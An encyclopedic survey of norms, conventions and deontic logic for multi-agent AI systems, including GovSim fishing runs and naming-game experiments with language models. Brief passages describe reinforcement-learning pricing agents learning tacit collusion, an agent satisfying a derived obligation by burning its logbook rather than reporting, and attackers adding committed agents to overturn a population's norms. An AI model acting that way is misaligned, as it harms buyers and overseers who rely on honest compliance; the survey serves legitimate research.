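# Norms, conventions and obligations as specifications for multi-agent AI systems

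## Agents, norms and system-level goals

In multi-agent systems research, a norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group can violate. Norms cover what an agent must do (obligations), must not do (prohibitions) and may do (permissions). Software designers use them when several programs share an environment and nobody can write all of them. The designer states a standard, decides what happens if a program breaks it, and leaves the individual steps to whoever builds the programs. The approach grew out of philosophical logic and research on groups of robots in the early 1990s. It has become pressing again because organisations now deploy programs that run on language models, and these increasingly interact with programs built by others.

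### Agents, traces and specifications

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and pursues a goal. The older literature defines agents a little more strictly. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists the classic properties: an agent runs without human intervention, responds to changes around it, takes the initiative, and can interact with other agents. A language-model agent chooses its actions using a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes this kind of agent as working in a loop: the model plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools it has, observes what happened, and starts again. Ordinary software around the model, which the framework calls the harness,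 translates the model's output into actions and the outcomes back into input.

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in a shared environment. Moses and Tennenholtz, in *Artificial Social Systems*, give the example of a large warehouse where fifty robots fetch and store products for tens of customers at a time. One robot's actions can spoil another's plan, and the robots may not share a goal, since they may be working for different customers. In many systems, different parties also build and own the agents.

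One run of such a system leaves a trace, the recorded sequence of actions and states. For the warehouse, this would be a list of each robot's position and movement at every tick of the clock. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a trace as a finite sequence of states, where a state assigns true or false to each of a fixed set of statements about the system. A trace records behaviour and its results but not the reasons for it, so a robot programmed to keep right can leave the same trace as one that keeps right because of a sticking wheel.

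A specification states what a system should do without saying how, and so separates acceptable traces from unacceptable ones. A system-level goal is a property that the designers want all the system's traces to have, such as "no two robots ever collide" or "the fish stock lasts". A norm specifies how the individual agents should behave. Much of the difficulty of the subject comes from the gap between what norms require of individual agents and what the goal requires of the whole system.

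### Why designers write norms

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) reject two extreme ways to make a building full of robots work without accidents. The first is to have a single programmer write the code for every robot and think through every possible interaction. But they had in mind a plan to fill a new Stanford building with about a hundred robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. Robots would come and go, and the whole population would have to be reprogrammed each time one arrived. The second is to let everyone program as they like and have the robots resolve conflicts as they arise, through a central controller or by negotiation. The controller may then receive more requests than it can handle, or the robots may end up negotiating at every step.

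Moses and Tennenholtz propose a middle way, which they call a social law. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, the robots avoid head-on collisions without a controller or negotiation. Each programmer gives up plans that involve driving on the left, but can rely on all the other robots to keep right. The designer has to restrict the agents enough to keep their plans from clashing, while still leaving them able to reach their goals. Moses and Tennenholtz call this balance the "golden mean". A ban on all movement in the warehouse, for example, would prevent collisions but also make deliveries impossible.

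The guarantee holds only if all the programmers obey. Tennenholtz (1998) later conceded that the theory had assumed this, and that some laws might be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer, as is common for current agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance the agents have. One organisation may govern every agent, or several may agree on rules for a shared platform without having direct access to each other's agents. On the open internet there is no central authority. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) finds the same openness in an ordinary office block, where agents act for parties with partly conflicting interests, the membership changes, and no designer can assume a shared objective.

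Norms can also be useful where one party owns every agent, because even the owner of a language-model agent does not write its individual steps. The robot literature did not have to face this problem. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of an agent that books flights for a conference. On one occasion it picks a return flight after the last session, and on the next it picks one on the morning of the last day because that flight is on sale. The owner can instruct such an agent and check on it, but cannot predict its behaviour by reading a program.

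### What makes a norm different from a constraint

Most constraints that programmers write are not norms. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum explain the difference with database examples in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*. The rule that a person's age never decreases is a hard constraint, so if a personnel database shows an employee getting younger, the database is wrong. The rule that a borrower returns a library book within three weeks is a soft constraint, because the library doesn't control the borrower and books do come back late. The database has to be able to record late books, since keeping track of them is part of its purpose. The specification therefore needs a second clause for when the borrower breaks the first one. In their example, a borrower who fails to return the book incurs an obligation to pay $2.

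The field came to treat agents' ability to decide whether to follow norms as essential. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) describes norms as soft constraints and includes this ability in its definition of a normative multi-agent system.

Designers can sometimes turn a norm into a hard constraint, which is called regimentation. The alternative is a sanction, which penalises the violator. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, use the example of a railway platform, where a gate that opens only for a valid ticket makes it physically impossible to break a ban on travelling without one. Regimentation works for many prohibitions but few obligations. No gate can make a customer pay for goods already delivered, for example, because the customer has to act. Singh, Arrott and colleagues, in *The Uses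 of Norms*, make much the same distinction from an engineering perspective. Where a participant is not really autonomous, a guard can let through only the compliant actions. Otherwise the system has to let participants act, then detect and handle violations.

### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation that tests whether language-model agents can share a resource without ruining it. In its best-known scenario, five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. A run lasts twelve rounds. In each round, the agents privately choose their catches, the simulation carries them out simultaneously and publishes them, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne limit. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it collapses permanently.

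Suppose the system-level goal is for the lake to survive all twelve seasons. Starting from a full lake, a total catch of $x$ tonnes leaves $100 - x$, which doubles to $2(100 - x)$. The stock returns to 100 as long as $2(100 - x) \ge 100$, so the five agents can take at most 50 tonnes in total, or 10 each. This suggests the norm that no agent may take more than 10 tonnes in a season. GovSim imposes no such quota, and the quota counts as a norm only because an agent can exceed it. If the simulation refused any request above 10 tonnes, the limit would be a hard constraint like the platform gate.

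Here are the first four seasons of a trace that complies with the quota and of a trace that does not.

| Season | Complying trace: stock at start | Catches | Left | Violating trace: stock at start | Catches | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 100 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 80 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 100 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 60 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
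| 4 | 100 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 20 | 20 in all, though each agent wants 10 | 0 |

The violating trace contains only one violation, in the first season. Every agent respects the quota after that, but the lake is still empty three seasons later, because a quota of 10 tonnes each sustains the stock only when the lake is full. If the stock is $d$ tonnes short of 100 and the agents take 50, the remaining $50 - d$ tonnes double to $100 - 2d$. The shortfall therefore doubles every season, from 20 to 40 to 80 tonnes, until no fish are left.

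Both opening seasons have counterparts in real runs. In a run from *Theory of Scene* (2026), all five agents took 10 tonnes in the first month without anyone proposing it. The uneven season comes from the *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), in which four agents running on DeepSeek-V3 took 10 tonnes each and a fifth, running on GPT-4o-mini, took 20. After a discussion, the agents agreed to take 10 each from the next month, reasoning that this would leave 50 tonnes, which would double to 100. The norm was sensible, but their calculation assumed a full lake of 100 tonnes. By GovSim's rules, the lake would have stood at 80 after the catch of 60, and a further catch of 50 would have left 30. The agents actually took 46.

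### Three sets of traces

Let $A$ be the set of traces that actually occur, $N$ the set that the norms allow, and $G$ the set that meet the system-level goal. Dell'Anna and colleagues keep $N$ and $G$ separate. They first sort recorded traces by whether the system met its objective, then look for a norm that agents violate in the bad traces and obey in the good ones.

A designer cannot make the goal itself the norm, so that $N$ and $G$ coincide, when no single agent directly controls whether the goal is met. Dell'Anna and colleagues illustrate this with road traffic. The goal is that vehicles do not collide, but whether a car collides depends partly on the other cars, so the norm must instead cover something each driver directly controls, such as speed. Similarly, no agent controls the stock in the lake, but each controls its own catch. Designers therefore regulate what agents control in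 the hope of achieving the system-level goal, though the norms they choose may not achieve it.

This leaves two questions about any system of norms:

- Do the agents comply? In symbols, is every trace in $A$ also in $N$?
- Does compliance deliver the goal? Is every trace in $N$ also in $G$?

If both answers are yes, every trace that occurs meets the goal, but a yes to one is no evidence for the other. Suppose four agents take 5 tonnes each and the fifth takes 15. The fifth has violated the quota, but the total is only 35 tonnes, so the lake refills completely and the goal is met. Suppose instead that a hard winter has left the lake at 80 tonnes before the first season. Five agents who each take their full quota comply with the norm but deplete the lake in the third season. The quota and the agents' behaviour have not changed, but the designer had assumed a larger starting stock and had not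 written that assumption into the norm.

The two questions also require different evidence. Researchers have to observe agents to learn whether they comply, and the answer may change with the next model. For a lake with known rules, they can calculate whether compliance suffices before any agent has fished, but the rules of real environments are rarely known.

The five agents in *Theory of Scene* spent the first month behaving exactly as a quota would require, though nobody had set one. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, would probably not call this a norm. They look at groups from outside and define a norm as a regularity in behaviour that members maintain through their reactions to one another, and that could have been different in a similar group. Agents that each work out the same best response on their own don't meet this definition, because their reactions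 to one another aren't what maintains the regularity. The definition suits the study of what groups of agents develop by themselves, which is closer to the topic of conventions (regularities that each member prefers to follow if the others do). A designer's norm is different because a quota is in force from the day the designer issues it, even if all five agents ignore it.

### From deontic logic to prompts

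Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, is the older side of the subject. McNamara and Prakken, in their *Introduction* to the field, date its start as a discipline to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Computer scientists took it up because they needed to describe behaviour that is illegal but possible, which the usual specification languages tended to rule out. Their first international workshop met in Amsterdam in December 1991, according to the *Review of deontic logic in computer science*.

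A month later the journal *Artificial Intelligence* received the manuscript of Shoham and Tennenholtz's paper on social laws. This second line of work, on artificial social systems, dealt with robots and algorithms, while the logicians wrote about libraries and contracts. Its researchers looked for restrictions that would let agents reach their goals, but they contributed little on disobedience. In 1994 Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin published *Rules of Encounter*, a book on automated negotiation. Its title reflects a similar outlook, in which the designer is responsible for the rules but not for the negotiators.

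The two lines of research met in a community that called itself "normative multi-agent systems", or NorMAS. It held a symposium in 2005 and seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2007, 2009 and 2012. Researchers also built working infrastructure, including two systems cited in *Institutional AI* (2026): ISLANDER, a tool for drawing up the rules and roles of an "electronic institution", and AMELI, which enforced such rules while the agents were running. But in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2012), their report on the last seminar, Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues complained that many researchers were developing their own ad hoc concepts for lack of a unified theory.

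All this work required someone to translate each norm into logic by hand. A typical formula, in an example from Bădică and colleagues, means that agent A is obliged to pay a fee if it enters the park. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) presents language models as a way to avoid this labour, since they can work from a norm's ordinary wording. Dignum and Dignum were critical of existing systems of language-model agents, and their 2025 table of classic multi-agent concepts marks norms, institutions and roles as "Not modeled" in them. Researchers have since begun to model these concepts, and *Institutional AI* draws directly on the electronic institutions of the earlier period.

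Norms for AI agents are now often just sentences in the agents' instructions. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the norms are written in plain English in the agents' prompts, and the only formal part is a function that takes the transcript of an agent's behaviour and returns 0 if it satisfies the norms and 1 if it violates them. The paper assumes that this function is always right. That is a mild assumption for "take no more than 10 tonnes", which anyone who knows the size of the catch can check, but a strong one for "fish responsibly", because two careful readers of the same transcript could disagree about whether it satisfies the norm.

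## Conventions and how agents settle on them

Groups also end up with rules that nobody wrote. Some are conventions, which members prefer to follow if the others do, although a different rule would also have worked. The usual example is which side of the road people drive on. The philosopher David Lewis analysed such cases in *Convention* (1969), and his account is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026).

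### Lewis's account

Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, meet head-on in a corridor. Each has to move to its own left or right, and they can't communicate. If they choose the same side, they pass. Otherwise they block each other. Passing is worth 1 to each robot and blocking is worth 0. The first number in each cell is robot A's payoff.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
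| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

"Both left" and "both right" are equilibria because neither robot could do better by changing its own choice alone. Neither robot would do better if only the other changed its choice, either, so Lewis calls them coordination equilibria. A coordination problem has at least two coordination equilibria, and the agents' interests mostly coincide.

The payoffs alone don't determine which side the robots should pick, because each robot's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A expects B to keep right with probability $p$, then keeping right is worth $p$ to A and keeping left is worth $1 - p$, so A should keep right when $p > 1/2$.

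Such expectations can come from an agreement, but Lewis was mainly interested in how people manage without one, and his answer was precedent. If both robots went right last time and got past each other, even by pure luck, each has some reason to expect the other to go right again. When both do, they add another precedent, which strengthens the expectation for the next meeting.

In Lewis's first, rough definition, a regularity in a group's behaviour in some recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform if the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem and conforming is one of its coordination equilibria. His later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) examines clause by clause, explicitly requires an alternative regularity that would have served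 as well. It also requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows these conditions hold, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Several philosophers reject the common knowledge requirement, and a simple learning program would fail it because it has no beliefs about what other programs know.

A rule can be a convention even if an authority also enforces it. Lewis's example is the highway patrol, which punishes Americans who drive on the left. Suppose the building's owner fines a robot 0.2 each time it keeps left. Two robots that both keep left now get 0.8 each, but one that switches to the right alone gets 0, so "both left" is still an equilibrium. The fine only makes keeping right a little easier to establish, by lowering the confidence A needs that B will keep right from 0.5 to 0.4. To remove the left-hand equilibrium, the fine would have to exceed 1, the value of getting past.

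### Conventions, social norms and habits

Neither robot in the corridor gains anything by departing from the convention alone. But in GovSim, the fishing simulation, an agent that takes 20 tonnes from the lake instead of 10 lands 10 more tonnes this season whatever the others do. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for informal rules for situations like the fishing one, where interests conflict but everyone could gain from restraint. Her usage is narrower than the one common in multi-agent systems.

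Two fishers get 2 each if both hold back and 1 each if both grab what they can. If only one grabs, that one gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever one fisher does, the other does better by grabbing, so both grab and end up with 1. Bicchieri argues that a social norm turns such a game into a coordination game. For example, each fisher might dislike cheating a partner who holds back, and this dislike might reduce the payoff from doing so by 2. Grabbing from such a partner then yields 1 instead of 3, so each fisher does best by holding back if the other does and grabbing if the other grabs. There are now two equilibria, as in the corridor, and which one the fishers reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

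This makes social norms fragile in a way that conventions are not. Bicchieri says that if an agent stops expecting enough others to comply, it returns to the original game and behaves selfishly. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, add that people's willingness to follow a social norm also depends on normative expectations, roughly what they believe others think they ought to do. Following the corridor convention only requires a robot to predict which way the other will go.

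A shared habit does not depend on any expectations. Bicchieri's example is brushing her teeth in the morning, which she would do whether or not anyone else did. A fleet of robots set at the factory to keep right has a habit in this sense. Its traces could be identical to those of a fleet whose robots learned to keep right by adapting to one another. To tell the two fleets apart, someone would have to put robots that keep left into the corridor and see whether the others adjust.

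### How a convention emerges from local encounters

Precedent explains why two robots that keep meeting will settle on a side. It's less obvious how a large group does so when most pairs have never met. Researchers study this in simulations where each agent follows a simple update rule. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes the rule of the naming game, a well-studied model in which agents have to agree on a word for an object. Each agent keeps a list of words, which starts empty.

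1. The simulation picks two agents at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker picks a word at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer already has that word, both agents delete everything else from their lists.
4. If not, the hearer adds the word to its list.

The same rule works for choosing a side of the corridor. Here is one possible run with four robots, where L means left and R means right.

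| Encounter | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A proposes L to B | L | L | – | – |
| 2. C proposes R to D | L | L | R | R |
| 3. A proposes L to C | L | L | R, L | R |
| 4. C proposes R to D | L | L | R | R |
| 5. D proposes R to B | L | L, R | R | R |
| 6. C proposes R to B | L | R | R | R |
| 7. B proposes R to A | L, R | R | R | R |
| 8. D proposes R to A | R | R | R | R |

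After eight encounters all the robots keep right, and under this rule they will never change. Each robot saw only its own encounters, and none counted votes. The outcome also depended on luck. Before the fourth encounter, C had both sides on its list and happened to pick R. If it had picked L, all four lists would have contained L and only two would have contained R, so the group would probably have ended up on the left.

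Other simulations replace this rule with imitation or learning from payoffs. *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2019) surveys this work. In one experiment it covers, actions with equal payoffs became the norm equally often, and agreement took longer when there were more actions to choose from. Agreement also depends on which agents interact. When agents lived in tight communities with few links between communities, each community settled on its own convention and the population as a whole never agreed. A smaller group can keep such a "sub-convention" for an entire simulation.

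Researchers usually say that a convention has emerged once a fixed share of the population has adopted the same behaviour. That share has ranged from 35 to 100 per cent, and most of the work that Morris-Martin and colleagues cite uses 90. These thresholds are fairly arbitrary, and even a high one may be too low for a given purpose. For example, if 90 per cent of the robots in a building keep right, the rest keep left and they meet at random, the chance that two robots block each other when they meet in a corridor is $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$.

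Morris-Martin and colleagues found little or nothing in the literature about how long the agreement must last, so a group that flips back and forth could count as having a norm each time it passes the threshold. They also question whether "norm" is the right word, since in most of these simulations the agents have no concept of a norm. The agents learn which action is rewarded, and an observer infers a norm from what they do.

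### Naming games among language models

In a 2025 study in *Science Advances*, Flint Ashery and colleagues had language models play a naming game. The standard set-up used a population of 24 agents running on the same model. At each step the program paired two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a pool of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained its last five interactions and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt did not mention that the agent belonged to a population, so the instructions did not reward agreement across the whole group.

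Every population converged on a single letter anyway. This held for all four models (three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded). It also held in checks with up to 200 agents, and when agents could choose from all 26 letters of the alphabet.

In the theoretical model, each letter is equally likely to become the convention. Among the language models, some letters won much more often than others, even though the program shuffled the list of letters for every agent at every interaction. Individual preference was part of the cause. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, because agents with empty memories already favoured it heavily. But a collective bias also appeared where agents had no detectable preference at the start.

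The researchers traced this effect with a pool of only two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically neutral. After one interaction, it nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch, so its choices were still balanced when averaged over the possible histories. By the third interaction, the average for M had risen to 56.3 per cent because the agent treated mirror-image histories differently. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 84.8 per cent of the time, but with the letters swapped it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Repeated across a population, this small asymmetry tipped most runs towards M, though testing one agent with an empty memory would not have revealed it.

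Group size also affects which convention agents settle on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded, such as "her" and "his". To simulate populations too large to run directly, they extracted each model's choice probabilities for every possible memory and had simple programs sample from them. Interaction sometimes amplified agents' individual preferences, sometimes reversed them, and sometimes created a preference where agents had been neutral. As populations grew, the favoured word won more often, and above a threshold size it won every time the population reached agreement. That threshold was two agents for one combination of model and word pair and about ten thousand for another. In small groups, chance early on can lead either word to win, but in large groups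 chance averages out and the models' slight preferences determine the outcome.

Conventions also differ in how easily a minority can overturn them. Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations of language models in full agreement on one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter was established. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Earlier experiments with people had found a tipping point of about 25 per cent.

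Each of these populations consisted of copies of one model. Open systems will mix models from different developers, and it's hard to predict what a mixed group would do, since Flint and colleagues found that two models favoured "her" and two favoured "his". *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested newer models (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-5 mini) in groups of 20 to 500 and measured how strongly the majority opinion influences an agent. This influence stayed the same or grew slightly with group size, while the agents' own leaning towards one opinion tended to weaken. This suggests that a large group will hold on to an established majority view at least as firmly as a small one.

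### Three tests for a norm

Bicchieri concluded from cases like tooth-brushing that behaviour alone can't show whether a group has a norm, and that one has to look at people's expectations. This is difficult with language models, because researchers can't easily tell what a model expects, or whether "expecting" is the right description. Anagnou and Salge try to manage without expectations by intervening in the group instead. Their definition yields three tests:

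- **Regularity.** Does behaviour become more alike across the group?
- **Social maintenance.** Does the regularity disappear if the agents can no longer reward or punish one another? Maintenance requires that the agents can affect each other, that each has a stake (something it acts as if it cares about), and that others can help or harm that stake.
- **Multiple equilibria.** If the system runs many times under similar conditions, does it settle on different behaviour in different runs?

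Animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the only water source pass the regularity test but fail the social maintenance test, because the landscape explains their behaviour. The factory-set robots also fail the social maintenance test, because they would keep right even in a simulation where robots could drive straight through each other. As an exception, regularities that the same community once maintained and has since internalised still count as norms.

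The test of multiple equilibria is meant to capture the arbitrariness that Lewis also required. Anagnou and Salge illustrate it with sharecropping contracts in more than 300 Indian villages. Almost everyone in a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages, even those with similar soil and rainfall.

High-frequency trading fails this test. Trading firms compete to react to price changes a few milliseconds before their rivals. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated fibre-optic cable cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. The firms all get faster because of one another, since a firm without competitors would have no reason to pay for speed. But every market with continuous trading produces the same race towards the fastest speed that technology allows. If the firms in one market all held back, any of them could break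 the arrangement by investing in speed, and the others could not punish it. Anagnou and Salge call this social scaffolding, meaning that the agents maintain the regularity but the structure of their interaction fixes the outcome. The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that exchanges could end the race by replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions.

Calvano and colleagues (2020) had reinforcement learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms adjusted their choices by trial and error according to the reward they received, and they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one undercut the others, they responded with a temporary price war. Across 1,000 runs with identical parameters, they converged on different prices. Anagnou and Salge contrast the algorithms with the trading firms because the algorithms can punish each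 other and reach many outcomes instead of one.

Lewis had described much the same thing in 1969. In one of his examples, companies dare not explicitly agree on prices, because that would be an illegal conspiracy, but they reach a tacit understanding by responding to each other's prices. He counted this as a convention. In Bicchieri's terms it looks more like a social norm, because each company would be tempted to undercut the others if nobody retaliated.

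Anagnou and Salge also apply their tests to two studies of language models. In the first, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave a model questions that it could answer correctly by itself, along with a list of other "participants" who had all given the same wrong answer. The model often switched to the wrong answer, especially when the majority was larger or the model was less certain. This regularity fails the test of social maintenance because the other participants are lines of text that can't react to the model. Anagnou and Salge suggest that the model picked up the habit from the writing of people who faced social pressure. They call this an "emulated" regularity, and expect that such tendencies could turn into real norms once models can reward and punish each other.

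The second study, the naming game of Flint Ashery and colleagues, passes the tests. The agents converge on a letter, each agent's score depends on its partner's choice, and different runs end on different letters. It passes the last test only weakly, though, because of the strong collective bias. Flint Ashery and colleagues also found a threshold group size above which every population that agrees settles on the same letter. Above that size, the same game fails the test of multiple equilibria, and the regularity becomes social scaffolding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, and this result is easier to describe that way than as a pass or a fail.

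There are two reasons for caution about the pass. Anagnou and Salge infer social maintenance from the rules of the game, not from a run with the points removed, and the experimenters told the agents to care about points. The study therefore shows that language models can sustain a convention when they have a stake in it, but it gives little evidence about which conventions they would form if a company told them only to "get a good deal".

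### An emergent convention as a specification

An existing convention is almost as useful as a written rule to someone building one more robot for the corridor. The builder can use it to predict what the other robots will do, and the new robot does best by following it. Nobody needs to monitor the corridor or punish violations, since a robot that breaks the convention mostly hinders itself.

However, a convention is a pattern in the traces that occur, and nobody chose it to meet the system-level goal. Suppose traffic in the corridor is one-way, all the doors are on one side, and the designer wants the robots to stay clear of people stepping out. All the robots should then keep to the side away from the doors. But if their payoffs reflect only getting past each other, they are just as likely to settle on the side with the doors, because either side works equally well for them. If the designer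 then writes this convention down as a norm, the robots will comply almost perfectly from the first day but still get in people's way.

The pricing algorithms are a real example of this. Their arrangement was stable and served the sellers at the expense of the buyers, whose interests played no part in the learning. A convention can even be bad for the agents that follow it. In an example Lewis took from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag if they all work together, or catch rabbits separately and eat badly. If they always hunt rabbits, no hunter gains by going after a stag alone, so they keep eating badly. Lewis counted this as a convention too. The philosopher Seumas Miller objects that a rabbit hunter doesn't care what the others hunt, but the hunters are stuck whether or not their habit counts as a convention.

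Conventions also give little guidance in new situations. Lewis imagines that I telephone you, the call cuts off, and I call back. The next day you call me, and we are cut off again. The precedent fits two rules. If the rule is that I call back, I should do so now, but if the original caller calls back, you should. Lewis thought people usually cope because they notice the same analogies, which is a less safe assumption for programs from different developers. A written rule can also be ambiguous, but its author can add a clause about who calls back.

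A designer who wants a particular rule can impose it from the start as a social law or try to steer the group towards it. Morris-Martin and colleagues describe simulations with "norm entrepreneurs", agents that always promote the same rule. The group adopted that rule, even if another had prevailed before, provided the entrepreneurs could reach about 30 per cent of the population. The method works equally well for anyone else who can add agents to the system, and Flint Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could use it to install their own norms. In the most fragile of their populations, one agent was enough to change the norm.

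## Obligations, prohibitions and commitments in formal terms

A designer who doesn't want to leave the rule to chance has to write it down. If a program will check the agents' traces against the rule, the rule also needs a meaning the program can compute. Logicians have been looking for such meanings since the 1950s. They learned the most from rules about what to do after breaking another rule, which are common but which their first systems couldn't express.

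### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic adds a single symbol to ordinary logic. The formula $Op$ means that it is obligatory that $p$, where $p$ is any statement that is either true or false, such as "agent A has reported its catch". Prohibition and permission don't need symbols of their own because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains, logicians can define both from obligation:

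- $Fp = O\neg p$. Reporting is forbidden if it is obligatory not to report.
- $Pp = \neg O\neg p$. Reporting is permitted if it is not obligatory not to report.

If neither $p$ nor its negation is obligatory, $p$ is optional. Every statement is then exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or optional.

Logicians usually interpret these formulas by considering all the ways things could go, called possible worlds, and marking some of them as acceptable. Reporting is obligatory if A reports in every acceptable world, permitted if A reports in at least one, and forbidden if A reports in none. If the worlds are traces, the acceptable ones are the set $N$ of traces that the norms allow. The actual world may not be acceptable, so $Op$ doesn't imply $p$, whereas in the logic of necessity whatever is necessary is also true.

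If $O(p \to q)$ and $Op$ both hold, then so does $Oq$. And $Op$ rules out $O\neg p$, because there is always at least one acceptable world and $p$ can't be both true and false in it.

The logic has some odd results even for simple obligations. If A is obliged to report its catch, then A reports it in every acceptable world. In each of those worlds it is also true that A reports its catch or burns its logbook, so the logic implies that A is obliged to do one or the other. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross raised this problem with the example of posting a letter or burning it. The result does no harm if a program checks every obligation, because burning the logbook without reporting still violates the original one. But an agent that picked only the derived obligation and satisfied it in the easiest way could burn the logbook and never report its catch.

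### Chisholm's puzzle

The philosopher Chisholm (1963), in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic*, found a more serious problem using four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

All four sentences could be true together, and none seems to follow from the others. Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only once somebody has broken another obligation. The late fee for a library book works the same way, as does almost any sanction.

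Let $g$ stand for "Jones goes" and $t$ for "Jones tells them". The most literal translation is $Og$, $O(g \to t)$, $\neg g \to O\neg t$ and $\neg g$. Jones ought to go, and ought to tell them if he goes, so $Ot$ follows. But he doesn't go, so $O\neg t$ also follows. Jones must tell them and must not tell them, which is a contradiction in this logic. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned this way could derive any obligation.

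In this translation, the symbol $O$ covers the whole of one conditional but only the second half of the other. Giving both conditionals the same form removes the contradiction but creates another problem.

| Duty if Jones goes | Duty if he doesn't go | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $O(g \to t)$ | $\neg g \to O\neg t$ | Contradiction |
| $O(g \to t)$ | $O(\neg g \to \neg t)$ | The duty if he doesn't go already follows from $Og$ |
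| $g \to Ot$ | $\neg g \to O\neg t$ | The duty if he goes already follows from $\neg g$ |

The reasoning that makes this duty redundant also yields the opposite duty. In ordinary logic, "if $a$ then $b$" is true whenever $a$ is false. Jones goes in every acceptable world, so "if he doesn't go, he keeps quiet" is true in all of them, but so is "if he doesn't go, he tells them". If a designer wrote a fine in this form, the logic would imply that a late agent is obliged to pay it and also obliged not to.

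One quick fix is to allow conflicting obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* argues that in any system of this family, a single conflict still makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. It also describes the pragmatic oddity. Suppose you ought to keep a promise, and you ought to apologise if you break it. Once you break it, the logic combines these into a single duty both to keep the promise and to apologise for not keeping it.

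### Conditional obligations

Standard deontic logic only separates acceptable worlds from unacceptable ones. Jones stays at home only in unacceptable worlds, and the logic cannot rank these worlds. Conditional deontic logics add a ranking. In these logics, $O(q \mid p)$ stands for "if $p$, then $q$ is obligatory", commonly interpreted to mean that $q$ holds in the best of the worlds where $p$ is true.

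For Jones, the best worlds are those where he goes and tells his neighbours he is coming. The next best are those where he stays at home and doesn't tell them he is coming. The worst are those where he goes without telling them, or tells them he is coming and doesn't go. He goes in the best worlds overall, tells them in the best worlds where he goes, and doesn't tell them in the best worlds where he stays at home. All of Chisholm's sentences are true under this ordering, without contradiction or redundancy.

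This still doesn't settle what Jones should do. Under the principle of factual detachment, a conditional duty becomes an actual one when its condition is true, so Jones should keep quiet. Under deontic detachment, it becomes actual when its condition is obligatory, so Jones should tell them. Accepting both principles without restriction brings the contradiction back, and logicians have disagreed about which to keep.

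Deontic detachment yields bad advice for Jones, since he isn't going. But factual detachment can also go wrong. In an example by James Forrester, if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If Doe is going to kill her, factual detachment yields a duty to kill her gently. Critics such as Judith DeCew object that a condition has to be settled, not merely true, before the duty follows. On Monday, someone who will break a promise on Friday can still keep it, so their duty on Monday is to keep it, not to apologise. Software designers usually settle the matter with a deadline, after which the agent can no longer comply.

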